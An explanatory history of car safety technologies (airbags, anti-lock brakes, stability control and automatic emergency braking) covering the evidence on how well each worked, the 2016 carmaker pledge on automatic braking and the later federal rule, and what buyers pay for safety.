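Before airbags were common, estimates of how well they worked varied widely. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that an airbag alone would reduce the risk of death by 40 percent, and an airbag with a lap belt by 66 percent. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated a larger effect: out of every 1,000 people in serious frontal crashes, 19.4 would die with no restraint, 5.4 with lap and shoulder belts and 4.0 with airbags. The researchers inferred these numbers from the severity of people's injuries because there were too few deaths to count.

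GM's airbag-equipped cars of 1974 to 1976 supplied the first real evidence. By 1979 they had covered more than 700 million miles, with five deaths and 62 moderate to critical injuries, half the ten deaths and 124 injuries that statisticians would have expected. But if ten deaths was the right expectation, chance alone would produce five or fewer about one time in 15. In 1976 a NHTSA analyst had examined a shorter period of the same record and found more deaths than the agency's estimate of the airbag's effectiveness implied.

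Once millions of cars had airbags, NHTSA estimated from deaths in ordinary traffic that a driver's airbag reduces the risk of death by about 14 percent for someone without a belt and about 11 percent for someone with one. GM's earlier estimate of 18 percent, which airbag supporters had dismissed as biased, was much closer to these figures than NHTSA's 40 percent. The benefit is larger in the crashes that engineers designed airbags for. In Kahane's example of head-on collisions, airbags would save about a quarter of the drivers who would still have died with three-point belts and better steering columns. These later figures describe people already in a crash, so they leave out risk compensation, which means driving less carefully because the car feels safer.

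Carmakers had also been right about a danger that airbag supporters played down. In 1969 GM told NHTSA that an airbag had thrown a dummy of a six-year-old backward with lethal force when the dummy was placed against the instrument panel. Three years later Lawrence Patrick, a researcher working for GM, showed that an airbag could seriously injure or kill baboons tied in positions like those of a child too close to the bag. GM's engineers reduced the force by using porous fabric and unrolling the bag from the lower part of the panel.

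Supporters answered that few children sat that way. The Insurance Institute watched 4,602 children leaving shopping centres in 1975 and found 123 (under 3 percent) in places where an airbag would hit them while it was still opening. Even that small share would mean many children at risk once most of a country's cars had passenger airbags. When GM raised the danger again in 1979, Joan Claybrook, then head of NHTSA, called the problem very narrow. In 1982 *Passive Restraint Systems* concluded from the record of the 10,000 airbag cars that the hazards of airbags were not significant.

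Passenger airbags became common in the 1990s and began to kill children in crashes the children would otherwise have survived. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Most of those killed were passengers, and the great majority of these passengers were children, many of them unbelted or in rear-facing infant seats close to the dashboard. Short drivers who sat near the steering wheel were also at risk.

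The American test made airbags more dangerous for small children. Standard 208 required passive restraints to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an adult man in a 30 mph crash, and a bag that can do this hits a small child very hard. Carmakers such as Mercedes that designed the airbag to supplement a belt still had to pass that test to sell their cars as complying with the rule. Ford was still worried about children in the front when it designed the Tempo, which had an airbag only for the driver. Companies later made the bags less forceful and, together with insurers and safety groups, urged parents to put children in the back seat.

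## Mercedes, Bosch and the spread of anti-lock brakes and stability control

Mercedes-Benz introduced anti-lock brakes (ABS), meant to help drivers avoid crashes, as an option on the S-Class in December 1978, two and a half years before it sold its first airbag. They cost DM 2,217.60. Electronic stability control (ESC), which uses much of the same hardware to stop skids, followed in 1995. Mercedes developed both systems with Bosch, which also supplied its rivals, and no law required either.

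### How anti-lock brakes work

A car can steer only while its front wheels are rolling. If the driver brakes hard enough to lock them, the car slides straight ahead, whichever way they point. Driving instructors used to teach people to pump the brake pedal, but few remembered to do it in an emergency, according to Mercedes-Benz's *An immensely important invention*.

ABS pumps the brakes for the driver. In the 1978 system, sensors at the front wheels and in the rear axle measured how fast the wheels were turning. When a wheel is about to lock, a control unit opens valves that lower the brake pressure. The wheel picks up speed, the unit raises the pressure again, and the cycle repeats many times a second while the driver keeps pressing hard. On fresh snow, sand or gravel, however, a locked wheel can stop the car sooner by pushing up a wedge in front of itself, as *Im Rückspiegel*, a German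 article from Auto-Medienportal for the system's fortieth anniversary, points out.

The idea of anti-lock brakes dates to 1928, when the German inventor Karl Wessel received a patent for a brake force regulator. Bosch patented its own device in 1936. By the mid-1950s aircraft and trains had working anti-skid systems, but the mechanical sensors of the time could not cope with the corners, rough roads and dirt that cars encounter. In 1967 Daimler-Benz, which made Mercedes cars, and Teldix, an electronics company in Heidelberg, solved this with sensors that detect a wheel's rotation by magnetic induction, without touching it.

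Teldix began work on an anti-lock system in 1964 and took the idea to Daimler-Benz two years later. On 12 December 1970, Daimler-Benz showed a working version to the press at its test track near Stuttgart. The system used analogue electronics, with complicated circuits built from many separate parts. According to Bosch's company history, winter trials proved the principle, but the electronics were not durable enough to sell.

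Digital electronics solved this problem. Integrated circuits put many components on one chip, so there were fewer parts to fail, and they could process the sensor signals within milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, so it would slide about 14 metres before a controller with a half-second delay responded.

Bosch had sold electronic fuel injection since 1967, so it already knew how to make electronics that survived in cars. It bought half of Teldix in 1973, took charge of ABS development in 1975 and bought the other half of Teldix in 1981. Zwischengas, a classic-car website, reports that Bosch needed five years to deliver the first fully digital control unit for testing.

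Mercedes calls the result a world first, but that is true only of the digital version. Zwischengas' *The anti-lock braking system and its development over many decades* lists several earlier systems, including a mechanical one from Dunlop on the British Jensen FF. American buyers could get anti-lock brakes on the Lincoln Continental Mark III and on Chrysler's Imperial, for which Bendix supplied the "Sure Brake" system. In *Hitting the Brakes*, a history of ABS, Johnson (2009) attributes the system to a loose community of companies, universities and government bodies that pursued many dead ends, rather than to a single inventor.

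### How Bosch supplied Mercedes's rivals

At DM 2,217.60, ABS cost nearly 50% more than the airbag and belt tensioner that Mercedes introduced in 1981. Mercedes offered ABS as an option on all its cars within two years. One Zwischengas article says it became standard in 1984 and another says 1986, but 1984 is the better date for the first models because it comes from the more detailed history. Mercedes-Benz Polska's *Układ ABS kończy 40 lat* (2018), a Polish press release, says that ABS was standard on every Mercedes car from October 1992.

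Mercedes was the only carmaker offering ABS for a very short time, if at all. Lechner, a Swiss motoring journalist writing in 1998, names the BMW 7 Series and the S-Class as the first cars that buyers could order with ABS, both in 1978. Mercedes began selling it only in December, so any lead within that year lasted a few weeks at most. None of the companies' histories mentions an exclusive agreement. BMW made ABS standard before Mercedes did, on the 745i, four years after the launch of ABS.

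Bosch had supplied a million anti-lock systems by 1986 and between five and six million by 1990. Mercedes built its millionth car with ABS about ten years after the launch, when it was making fewer than 600,000 cars a year. So it could have used no more than about 2.2 million of Bosch's systems by the end of 1990, and other carmakers must have bought most of the rest. In 1984 Bosch set up a joint venture in Japan, and the Mitsubishi Galant and Nissan Fairlady became available with ABS that year. American cars followed in 1985.

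Bosch sold other carmakers a finished system and gained from each sale, whereas Volvo's free patent left them to design a belt and find someone to make it. Permission alone would also have helped rivals less with ABS than with seat belts. A rival could take an S-Class apart and find the sensors and valves, but that would not have taught it how to write the control program or build electronics that lasted for years under a car.

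Bosch was also in a stronger position than the outside companies that had developed smog controls for California, because those companies depended on a few large American carmakers. Bosch could sell first to Mercedes and BMW, whose customers would pay high prices, and then make the system cheaper for everyone else as volume grew.

A supplier brings a device only to carmakers willing to pay for it. Sweden required three-point belts ten years after Volvo made them standard, while ABS took more than 25 years to reach every new car in Europe. It got there through an industry commitment, which Bosch says covered all passenger cars built from mid-2004. By then the systems were much cheaper, and most new cars probably had them already.

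### What ABS did to the number of crashes

ABS clearly worked on test tracks. A German study of past accidents predicted that fitting it to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. Its results in ordinary traffic were much less clear.

The best-designed early test of ABS took place in Munich. *Improved safety through improved technical measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) describes how researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without ABS. Random assignment matters because drivers who choose to buy ABS may be more careful than those who don't. The researchers collected accident records from 1981 to 1983, then studied the drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

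The two groups had about the same number of crashes, but of different kinds. Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, points out that the crashes ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented, so it probably reduced the total harm. Popular accounts often omit this. Auto-Medienportal says the study found more accidents with ABS, and dismisses it because it covered only about 50 drivers for a short time. If that number is right, the complaint about size is reasonable, because a study of 50 drivers could easily miss a 10 percent reduction in crashes.

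Insurance records, which cover far more cars, were no more encouraging. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an American research group funded by insurers, found no change in the frequency or severity of crashes. Canadian insurers received 9 percent fewer claims for cars with ABS, but the average claim was 10 percent larger, so the total cost of claims barely changed.

Evans, a researcher at General Motors, looked for the reason in police reports from five states. He compared the 1991 and 1992 versions of seven GM models that did not offer ABS in 1991 but had it as standard in 1992. All buyers of the 1992 cars got ABS, so the comparison largely avoids the problem of careful drivers being more likely to choose it.

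Evans's method compares the proportions of different kinds of crashes. In Texas, the cars with ABS had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones, a ratio of 0.186. The same models without ABS had 1,219 and 4,865, a ratio of 0.251. Before any correction, ABS seems to cut the ratio by 26 percent. The ratio was also about 10 percent lower for other 1992 cars than for other 1991 cars, partly because many of the newer cars were not yet on the road during the bad weather early in 1992. After correcting for this, Evans put the reduction at 18 percent in Texas and at a smaller figure for the five states together.

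| Type of crash, five states | Change with ABS | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| On wet roads, relative to dry roads | 10% lower | 3 points |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 22% lower | 11 points |
| Rolling over | 39% higher | 16 points |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, on wet roads | 32% lower | 8 points |
| Being hit from behind, on wet roads | 30% higher | 14 points |

These are relative risks, so a lower share of wet-road crashes could in principle mean more crashes on dry roads. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a car that stops sooner is less likely to hit the car in front and more likely to be hit by the car behind, especially if the car behind has ordinary brakes.

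The longest evaluation, published after ABS had been on sale for three decades, came to a similar conclusion. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, analysed American crashes from 1995 to 2007 for NHTSA. They found 6 to 8 percent fewer crashes with ABS, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. The net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero, according to Trailer/Body Builders' *ABS Doesn’t Reduce Fatalities, NHTSA Report Says*.

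### Whether drivers used up the benefit

One popular explanation is risk compensation, or less careful driving in a car that feels safer. Economists often call this the offset hypothesis. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, set out the reasoning for airbags and then extended it to ABS. In slightly simplified notation, they assume that a driver chooses a speed, and decides whether to buy the device, so as to get the highest value of

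E(U) = Y + V(s) − P(s, d) × L(s, d) − p × d

Y is the driver's income and V(s) is the value of the time saved by driving at speed s. P is the chance of an accident that causes an injury, and L is what that injury would cost. The device costs p, and d is 1 if the car has it and 0 if it doesn't.

The driver speeds up until the time saved by going slightly faster is worth no more than the added expected loss from an accident. A device that makes speed less dangerous reduces that added loss, so the driver goes faster. The theory can't predict whether the extra speed will cancel a little of the device's safety benefit, all of it, or more than all of it.

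Winston and colleagues studied which drivers acquired anti-lock brakes (ABS) and airbags, following 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996. During those years, 270 of them switched from a car without ABS to one with it, and 271 switched from a car without airbags to one with them. Married drivers were more likely to have both devices, and parents of young children were more likely to have ABS. The researchers found no sign that people with traffic violations, or others whom insurers consider risky, were especially likely to buy either device. They concluded that safety-minded drivers chose airbags and ABS.

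They then found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and took this as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips. The data are too limited to support such a definite conclusion. Only 16 of the accidents in the original sample caused an evident injury or worse. The estimate for airbags was a 20 percent reduction in such accidents, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. That is consistent with no benefit, but also with the 40 percent reduction NHTSA had once predicted. If airbags did achieve that reduction, there would be no shortfall for risk compensation to explain.

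The study also did not measure how fast or how closely people drove. To separate the effect of ABS from the habits of its buyers, the researchers relied partly on whether a driver had owned another car with ABS. They assumed that previous ownership affected the choice of car but not the chance of a crash. This assumption is doubtful, because a person who has bought ABS twice may well be unusually careful.

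Evidence on whether ABS changes how people drive is mixed. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways the Munich drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what ABS could do in some conditions. Winston and colleagues cite a finding that taxi drivers with ABS left smaller gaps to the car ahead. But when NHTSA measured car speeds on American roads, it found no significant difference between cars with and without ABS. Average speeds were slightly higher with ABS at every site, so a small effect is possible.

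Another explanation is that drivers who had learned to pump the pedal kept doing so in cars with ABS, releasing the brakes just when the system needed steady pressure. Some drivers must have done this, but it can't have been the main problem. If most had, Evans would not have found such a large drop in collisions with the vehicle ahead. Pumping also doesn't explain why ABS cars rolled over more often.

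The mix of crash types explains more than risk compensation does. A driver who brakes and swerves in panic slides straight ahead if the wheels lock. With ABS the driver can still steer, so the car may miss the obstacle but leave the road or cross into oncoming traffic. Evans cites a study of fatal crashes that fits this account, in which ABS raised the risk to people in the car and lowered it for other road users. These gains and losses could cancel out in the death toll even if nobody drove faster. Risk compensation probably added to the losses, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause.

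These findings came too late to influence most early buyers. Bosch delivered its ten millionth ABS in 1992, the first year covered by Evans's crash data. Judging by the later figures on deaths, buyers in Boulding and Purohit's study seem to have overvalued ABS. When doubts about ABS reached the public, some American dealers ordered cars without it so that they could advertise prices several hundred dollars lower, according to Auto-Medienportal. ITT Automotive, which also made anti-lock brakes, responded with an advertising campaign with the slogan "Safety is not an option".

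### Stability control and the overturned A-Class

ABS helps only when the driver brakes, but many cars leave the road because the driver takes a bend too fast or swerves. ESC, which Bosch and Mercedes sell as ESP, adds a sensor that measures the car's yaw rate, or how quickly it is rotating. A control unit compares this with the direction the driver is steering. If the tail starts to swing out in a left-hand bend, the system brakes the right front wheel, which pulls the nose back towards the intended path. It can also reduce the engine's power.

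Bosch began working on stability control in 1983. Anton van Zanten, who led its development there, recalled that no carmaker wanted the system at first, until Mercedes took it. In 1992 the two companies set up a joint team and gave it 36 months. The yaw-rate sensor, which came from aerospace engineering, was one of the team's hardest problems. autotrade.ie's *25 years of ESP* explains that such a sensor has to survive a single flight in a rocket but ten years in a car.

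ESC reached buyers in 1995. According to Bosch, it was standard only on S-Class cars with the 12-cylinder engine and optional on the others. It might have spread as slowly as ABS, but on 21 October 1997 the Swedish magazine *Teknikens Värld* tested how the new A-Class, the smallest Mercedes, handled a swerve to avoid an elk. The car tipped over at 78 km/h, according to the European Patent Office's *Anton van Zanten*.

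Mercedes made ESC standard on the A-Class from February 1998 and added it free to the 18,000 cars it had already delivered. The whole Mercedes range had it by the end of 1999. Bosch had to find sensors for far more cars than it had planned, so it spent DM 20 million on another production line in Nuremberg and had it running in less than three months.

No regulator had ordered this, so it counts as voluntary adoption, but Mercedes was trying to rescue an important new model. Mercedes-Benz itself says in *The test that changed everything* that the A-Class helped ESC to its breakthrough "rather involuntarily". Once the cheapest Mercedes had ESC, other companies found it awkward to treat the system as a luxury, and several soon followed.

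| | ABS | ESC |
|---|---|---|
| First sold by Mercedes | December 1978 | 1995 |
| Standard on every Mercedes car | October 1992 | 1999 |
| Bosch's ten millionth system | 1992 | 2003 |
| On all new cars in Europe | 2004, by industry commitment | 2014, by law |

By 2009, about 80 percent of new cars in Germany had ESC, so researchers could measure its effect on crashes before any mandate applied. The results were much better than for ABS. NHTSA's early studies, the first published in 2004, found that ESC reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by roughly a third in cars and by considerably more in sport utility vehicles. Because these studies counted crashes among people driving with the system, the reductions already reflect any risk compensation.

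ESC probably did better because it deals directly with loss of control and works without any action from the driver, including braking. Drivers also had no old habits that interfered with it. How many lives it has saved is less certain. Bosch puts the figure at more than 15,000 in the European Union by 2020, while autotrade.ie's account from the same anniversary gives "nearly 15,000" for Europe. Neither source shows how Bosch calculated the number.

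Mercedes and Bosch could not have known in 1995 how much better ESC would turn out to be than ABS. Both devices had performed well on test tracks, but Bosch had delivered millions of each before there was good evidence from the road. Buyers of ABS in the 1980s and the first buyers of ESC were therefore paying mostly for a benefit that had not yet been shown in everyday driving.

Although ABS was disappointing, it made the more successful ESC possible, since ESC uses the wheel sensors and brake valves that Bosch developed for ABS. In 1991 the US Congress told NHTSA to consider brake standards for cars, including a requirement for ABS, and the agency asked for public comments in 1994, according to NHTSA (1995). ABS eventually became mandatory in effect through a 2007 NHTSA rule that required ESC on all new light vehicles built from September 2011. Every ESC system available when the rule was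 issued included anti-lock brakes.

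## Automatic braking from Volvo's City Safety to the 2016 industry pledge

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a driver fails to brake in time for something ahead. Volvo introduced a low-speed version, City Safety, in 2008 and made it standard on the XC60, a midsize luxury SUV. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit AEB to nearly all the new cars they sold in the United States. They kept the promise, but it required only weak braking, and a stricter federal rule will not take effect before 2029.

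### How a car decides to brake

An AEB system uses radar, cameras or lasers to measure how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing, then calculates how soon the car will hit it. When little time remains, most systems warn the driver. If the driver still does too little, the system brakes.

City Safety used an infrared laser in the windscreen to detect vehicles up to 18 feet ahead, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Volvo City Safety loss experience* (2015). The system readied the brakes, then applied them if the driver did not react, but only at speeds up to 19 mph. It could prevent a crash if the car was going less than 9 mph faster than the vehicle ahead. At greater speed differences, it could only make the crash less severe. Volvo estimated that 75 percent of crashes happen at 19 mph or less. Fog, heavy rain and snow could interfere with the laser, and drivers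 could switch the system off.

A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, and its driver may stop trusting the system and turn it off. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by making the system brake later, but then the car has less room to stop.

Real emergencies are also rare. HLDI's figures imply that City Safety prevented about one claim for damage to an XC60 in every 67 years of driving. If the system had braked needlessly once a year, it would have made 67 false stops for each claim it prevented. Insurance claims don't show how often false stops happened.

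### What the insurance claims showed

HLDI compared the XC60 with other midsize luxury SUVs that lacked City Safety, using 129,127 insured vehicle years (one vehicle insured for one year). It adjusted for the driver's age, sex and marital status, the state, how crowded the local roads were, and several other factors. Every XC60 had City Safety, so the comparison did not depend on which buyers chose it. HLDI ran the study three times as more claims came in.

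| Reduction in XC60 claims | 2011 | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the insured car | 22.0% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Damage to other people's property | 26.6% | 14.6% | 14.3% |
| Injuries to other people | 51.1% | 33.3% | 27.5% |

The first result received wide publicity. HLDI announced in *High-Tech System on Volvos Is Preventing Crashes* (2011) that City Safety was preventing about a quarter of common low-speed crashes. By 2015 HLDI had nearly 18 times as much data, and the estimated reduction in property damage claims had fallen by almost half. But the estimate had hardly changed since 2012, and Volvo's S60 saloon showed a similar reduction of 15 percent. For the two models combined, HLDI found 14.5 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 28.6 percent fewer for injuries to other people.

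Volvo's reputation might attract careful drivers, which would make City Safety look better than it was. HLDI checked this by comparing the two models with Volvos that did not yet have the system, and the models with City Safety still did better on nearly every measure. The larger XC90, for example, had 34 percent more property damage claims than the XC60.

Two details suggest that City Safety may not explain the whole difference. The Infiniti EX35, which had no such system, had the same rate of property damage claims as the XC60. XC60 owners' claims for damage to their own cars, which include many crashes involving no other vehicle, also fell more than their claims for damage to other people's property. HLDI had expected the opposite from a system designed to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. HLDI suggested that City Safety also braked for other objects, as it did in tests. Some of the cars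 also had other crash-avoidance options that HLDI could not identify, though it thought few buyers had ordered them.

Even if the true effect was somewhat smaller, City Safety did much better in HLDI's insurance records than anti-lock brakes had. Later systems that combined a warning with automatic braking halved rear-end crashes, according to research NHTSA cited in 2017. A warning alone reduced them by nearly a third.

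### What the carmakers promised

In September 2015, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), HLDI's sister organisation, challenged the industry to make AEB standard. Ten companies agreed at once. On 17 March 2016 the two organisations announced that 20 had signed up, representing more than 99 percent of the US market.

Each company promised to have AEB on at least 95 percent of its vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded, starting with the production year that began on 1 September 2022. Companies had three more years to include vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, such as large pickups and vans.

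The required performance was low. IIHS (2016) tested cars at 12 and 25 mph, and a system passed if it cut the speed by 10 mph in either test or by 5 mph in both. A car could therefore pass by hitting the target at 15 mph instead of 25, which would still reduce its energy at impact by about two-thirds. But it could also pass by slowing from 25 to 20 mph and from 12 to 7. Systems did not have to detect pedestrians.

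The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected the same day in *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal* (2016). The group's director, Clarence Ditlow, called the deal "inadequate, unenforceable and expensive". He wanted a 40 mph test and complained that companies could keep selling AEB in costly option packages until 2022.

The AEB pledge set a deadline, and any company was free to move sooner, whereas the Justice Department had alleged common installation dates for smog controls.

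### Who was early and who was late

The carmakers reported the percentage of their lighter vehicles that met the terms in each production year, which ended on 31 August.

| Carmaker | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
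| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| BMW | 58 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Ford | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
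| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Kia | 5 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |

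Volvo had introduced City Safety, yet its figure for 2017 was only 68 percent. All its cars had low-speed automatic braking, but NHTSA explained that some lacked the forward collision warning that the pledge also required.

The Consumer Federation of America complained in *Automatic Emergency Braking, A Technological Vaccine Aimed at Reducing the Tragic Toll* (2017) that the voluntary approach favoured luxury buyers. The first year's figures largely support this, but Toyota already had AEB on 1.4 million vehicles, far more than any other company. By 2018 Toyota had AEB on 90 percent of its vehicles, while Porsche had it on 8 percent.

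IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) notes that the pledge had no intermediate targets. Elizabeth Dole's 1984 rule on passive restraints had set quotas for each year of its phase-in, but under the pledge a company could wait until the deadline. General Motors reported AEB that met the terms on 29 percent of its vehicles in 2019. If it built about as many vehicles that year as in 2017, roughly 2 million lacked it. In IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019), David Friedman of the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports warned that companies this far behind would show the need for a mandate.

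Most of the late companies caught up close to the deadline. Stellantis went from 43 to 96 percent in one year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). General Motors, Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover each rose by more than 20 points in the final year. These late increases are the best evidence that the pledge changed what companies did. Mercedes and Tesla had reached 95 percent by 2017 and would probably have done so without the pledge.

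The pledge set no separate target for heavier vehicles, so a company that built mostly lighter ones could leave the heavier ones without AEB and still reach 95 percent overall. By 2023 General Motors had reached that target with AEB on only 6 percent of its heavier vehicles, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Stellantis was the last company to meet the overall target, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2 December 2026).

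### Why outsiders could check the pledge

Ditlow was right that nobody could enforce the pledge in court, but outsiders could tell whether a company had kept its word. That is often difficult with voluntary promises, including those that AI developers make. The carmakers had promised a particular feature by a particular date, and IIHS's track test defined what counted as AEB. The companies posted their commitment letters and annual figures in a public government docket, and Consumer Reports kept its own count of the models that had AEB as standard equipment.

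The pledge's definition of automatic emergency braking (AEB) was strict. By Consumer Reports' count, Jaguar Land Rover had some form of AEB as standard on 92 percent of its 2020 models, but its official figure was zero because the company had not reported that its systems met the pledge's terms.

The checks had gaps because companies counted their own vehicles and vouched for their own systems. They could also stop reporting once they reached 95 percent, so some of the figures for 2022 and 2023 are repeats from earlier years. Honda kept reporting and slipped from 96 to 93 percent when it ran short of parts. A company that had stopped reporting could have slipped in the same way without anyone noticing.

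### The 2024 rule

In November 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to write a standard for AEB, and the agency issued one in spring 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the standard's requirements and the legal dispute that followed.

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
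| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness |
| Share of vehicles | 95 percent | All |
| Deadline for lighter vehicles | Production year from September 2022 | September 2029 for most carmakers |

The system must also brake automatically at speeds up to 90 mph when a crash with another vehicle is imminent. NHTSA expected the standard to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

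False alarms are harder to prevent when a system has to avoid a crash at 62 mph rather than 9 mph. A car braking hard on a dry road needs about 160 feet to stop from 62 mph, so the system must start braking nearly two seconds before impact. City Safety could wait until about a quarter of a second before impact to stop from 9 mph. In two seconds, the driver may still steer away or the vehicle ahead may turn off the road, which would make the braking unnecessary.

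The carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider, but in November 2024 the agency left the rule largely unchanged. On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their trade association, asked a federal appeals court to overturn it. The Alliance called the rule "practically impossible with available technology", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). On 20 January a new administration took office and ordered a review of pending rules. The court put the case on hold that February, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

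On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency explained that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. It also asked for data on false braking. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

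Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) objects that the industry had more than five years to prepare and that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. That figure is weak evidence that companies can meet the rule, because a car can have AEB and still fail a test at 62 mph. NHTSA's track results are more relevant, though the agency described them as preliminary.

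### What the pledge achieved

In 2016 NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make AEB standard three years sooner than a rule could, because the agency did not expect a mandate to be feasible before 2025. IIHS forecast that this earlier adoption would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. By 2019 it had raised the forecast to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries, citing research that AEB cut rear-end crashes by 50 percent rather than the 40 percent it had first assumed. That change alone would raise the number of crashes prevented by a quarter, but the forecast rose by half, so IIHS must have changed other assumptions too. Neither forecast includes an estimate of lives saved.

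The pledge looks even better when compared with the actual mandate, because nearly all new cars had basic AEB by 2023, six years before the current deadline and eight before the proposed one.

But the pledge may have caused part of that gap. In January 2016 three consumer groups petitioned NHTSA to require AEB, and in November Public Citizen's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2016) announced a lawsuit over the agency's failure to answer. NHTSA rejected the petition in January 2017. According to the summary in Justia's *Department of Transportation January 25, 2017* (2017), the agency said it had already taken significant steps to encourage companies to install the technology. NHTSA did not propose a rule until 2023, after Congress had ordered one.

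The 2024 rule's deadline falls almost eight years after Congress ordered the rule. At that pace, a rule begun in January 2016 would have taken effect in late 2023, a few months after the last companies met the pledge for lighter vehicles, so the pledge would have gained little time. However, the carmakers might have sued over that rule too, and the administration that took office in 2017 might have dropped it. NHTSA's estimate that the pledge gained three years is reasonable, but the agency was defending its own decision.

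By 2022 most carmakers' standard systems earned IIHS's top rating, which the pledge did not require, and many could detect pedestrians. The criticism that the pledge fixed a low standard is therefore only partly right. IIHS had encouraged these improvements by toughening its tests and award criteria. Yet most pedestrian systems still worked poorly in the dark, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common.

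An early mandate might not have solved that problem. Even Ditlow asked only for a 40 mph test in 2016, and NHTSA doubts that 2025 models can reliably meet the present rule. A rule written in 2017 would probably have required more than the pledge but much less than the 2024 rule, and NHTSA would have had to tighten it later.

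## Whether a reputation for safety paid

Volvo made City Safety standard on the XC60, so it had to recover the cost of the laser through a higher price, extra sales or a better reputation. Buyers may pay for a safety feature without paying more for a brand known for safety. Even if they pay for both, the company gains only if the extra revenue exceeds the cost of the equipment and advertising.

There is a fair amount of evidence on what buyers pay for safety features, but much less on brands and profits.

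### What buyers pay for a safer car

Economists use the value of a statistical life to measure what people pay for safety. It is the amount people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 10,000 people each pay $500 for a device that will save one of them, together they have paid $5 million to avoid one death.

Cars differ in many ways besides their risk of death, so the gap between two cars' prices doesn't by itself show what buyers pay for a lower risk. To isolate that amount, researchers use the price-splitting method that Boulding and Purohit applied to anti-lock brakes and airbags.

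Atkinson and Halvorsen (1990), in *The Valuation of Risks to Life*, made the first such estimate from the car market, $3.357 million in 1986 dollars. They used 112 new car models from 1978, according to Mount, Schulze and colleagues (2004), in *Economic Valuation of Mortality Risk Reduction*. Atkinson and Halvorsen also accounted for drivers' characteristics, because a model's death rate depends on who drives it as well as how it is built. Mount and colleagues also describe a 1995 study in which Dreyfus and Viscusi used a 1988 survey of the cars that American households owned. Dreyfus and Viscusi allowed for people giving less weight to benefits that arrive years later, and their estimates ranged from $2.6 million to $3.7 million.

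Both studies had an odd result. Cars that burned more fuel cost more, though buyers should pay less for a car that is expensive to run. Mount and colleagues suggest that manufacturers already make each kind of car as economical as is worthwhile, so a car burns more fuel mainly because it is safer or faster. In their model, a person living alone keeps paying for safety until

value of a statistical life = −(P<sub>r</sub> + G × F<sub>r</sub>)

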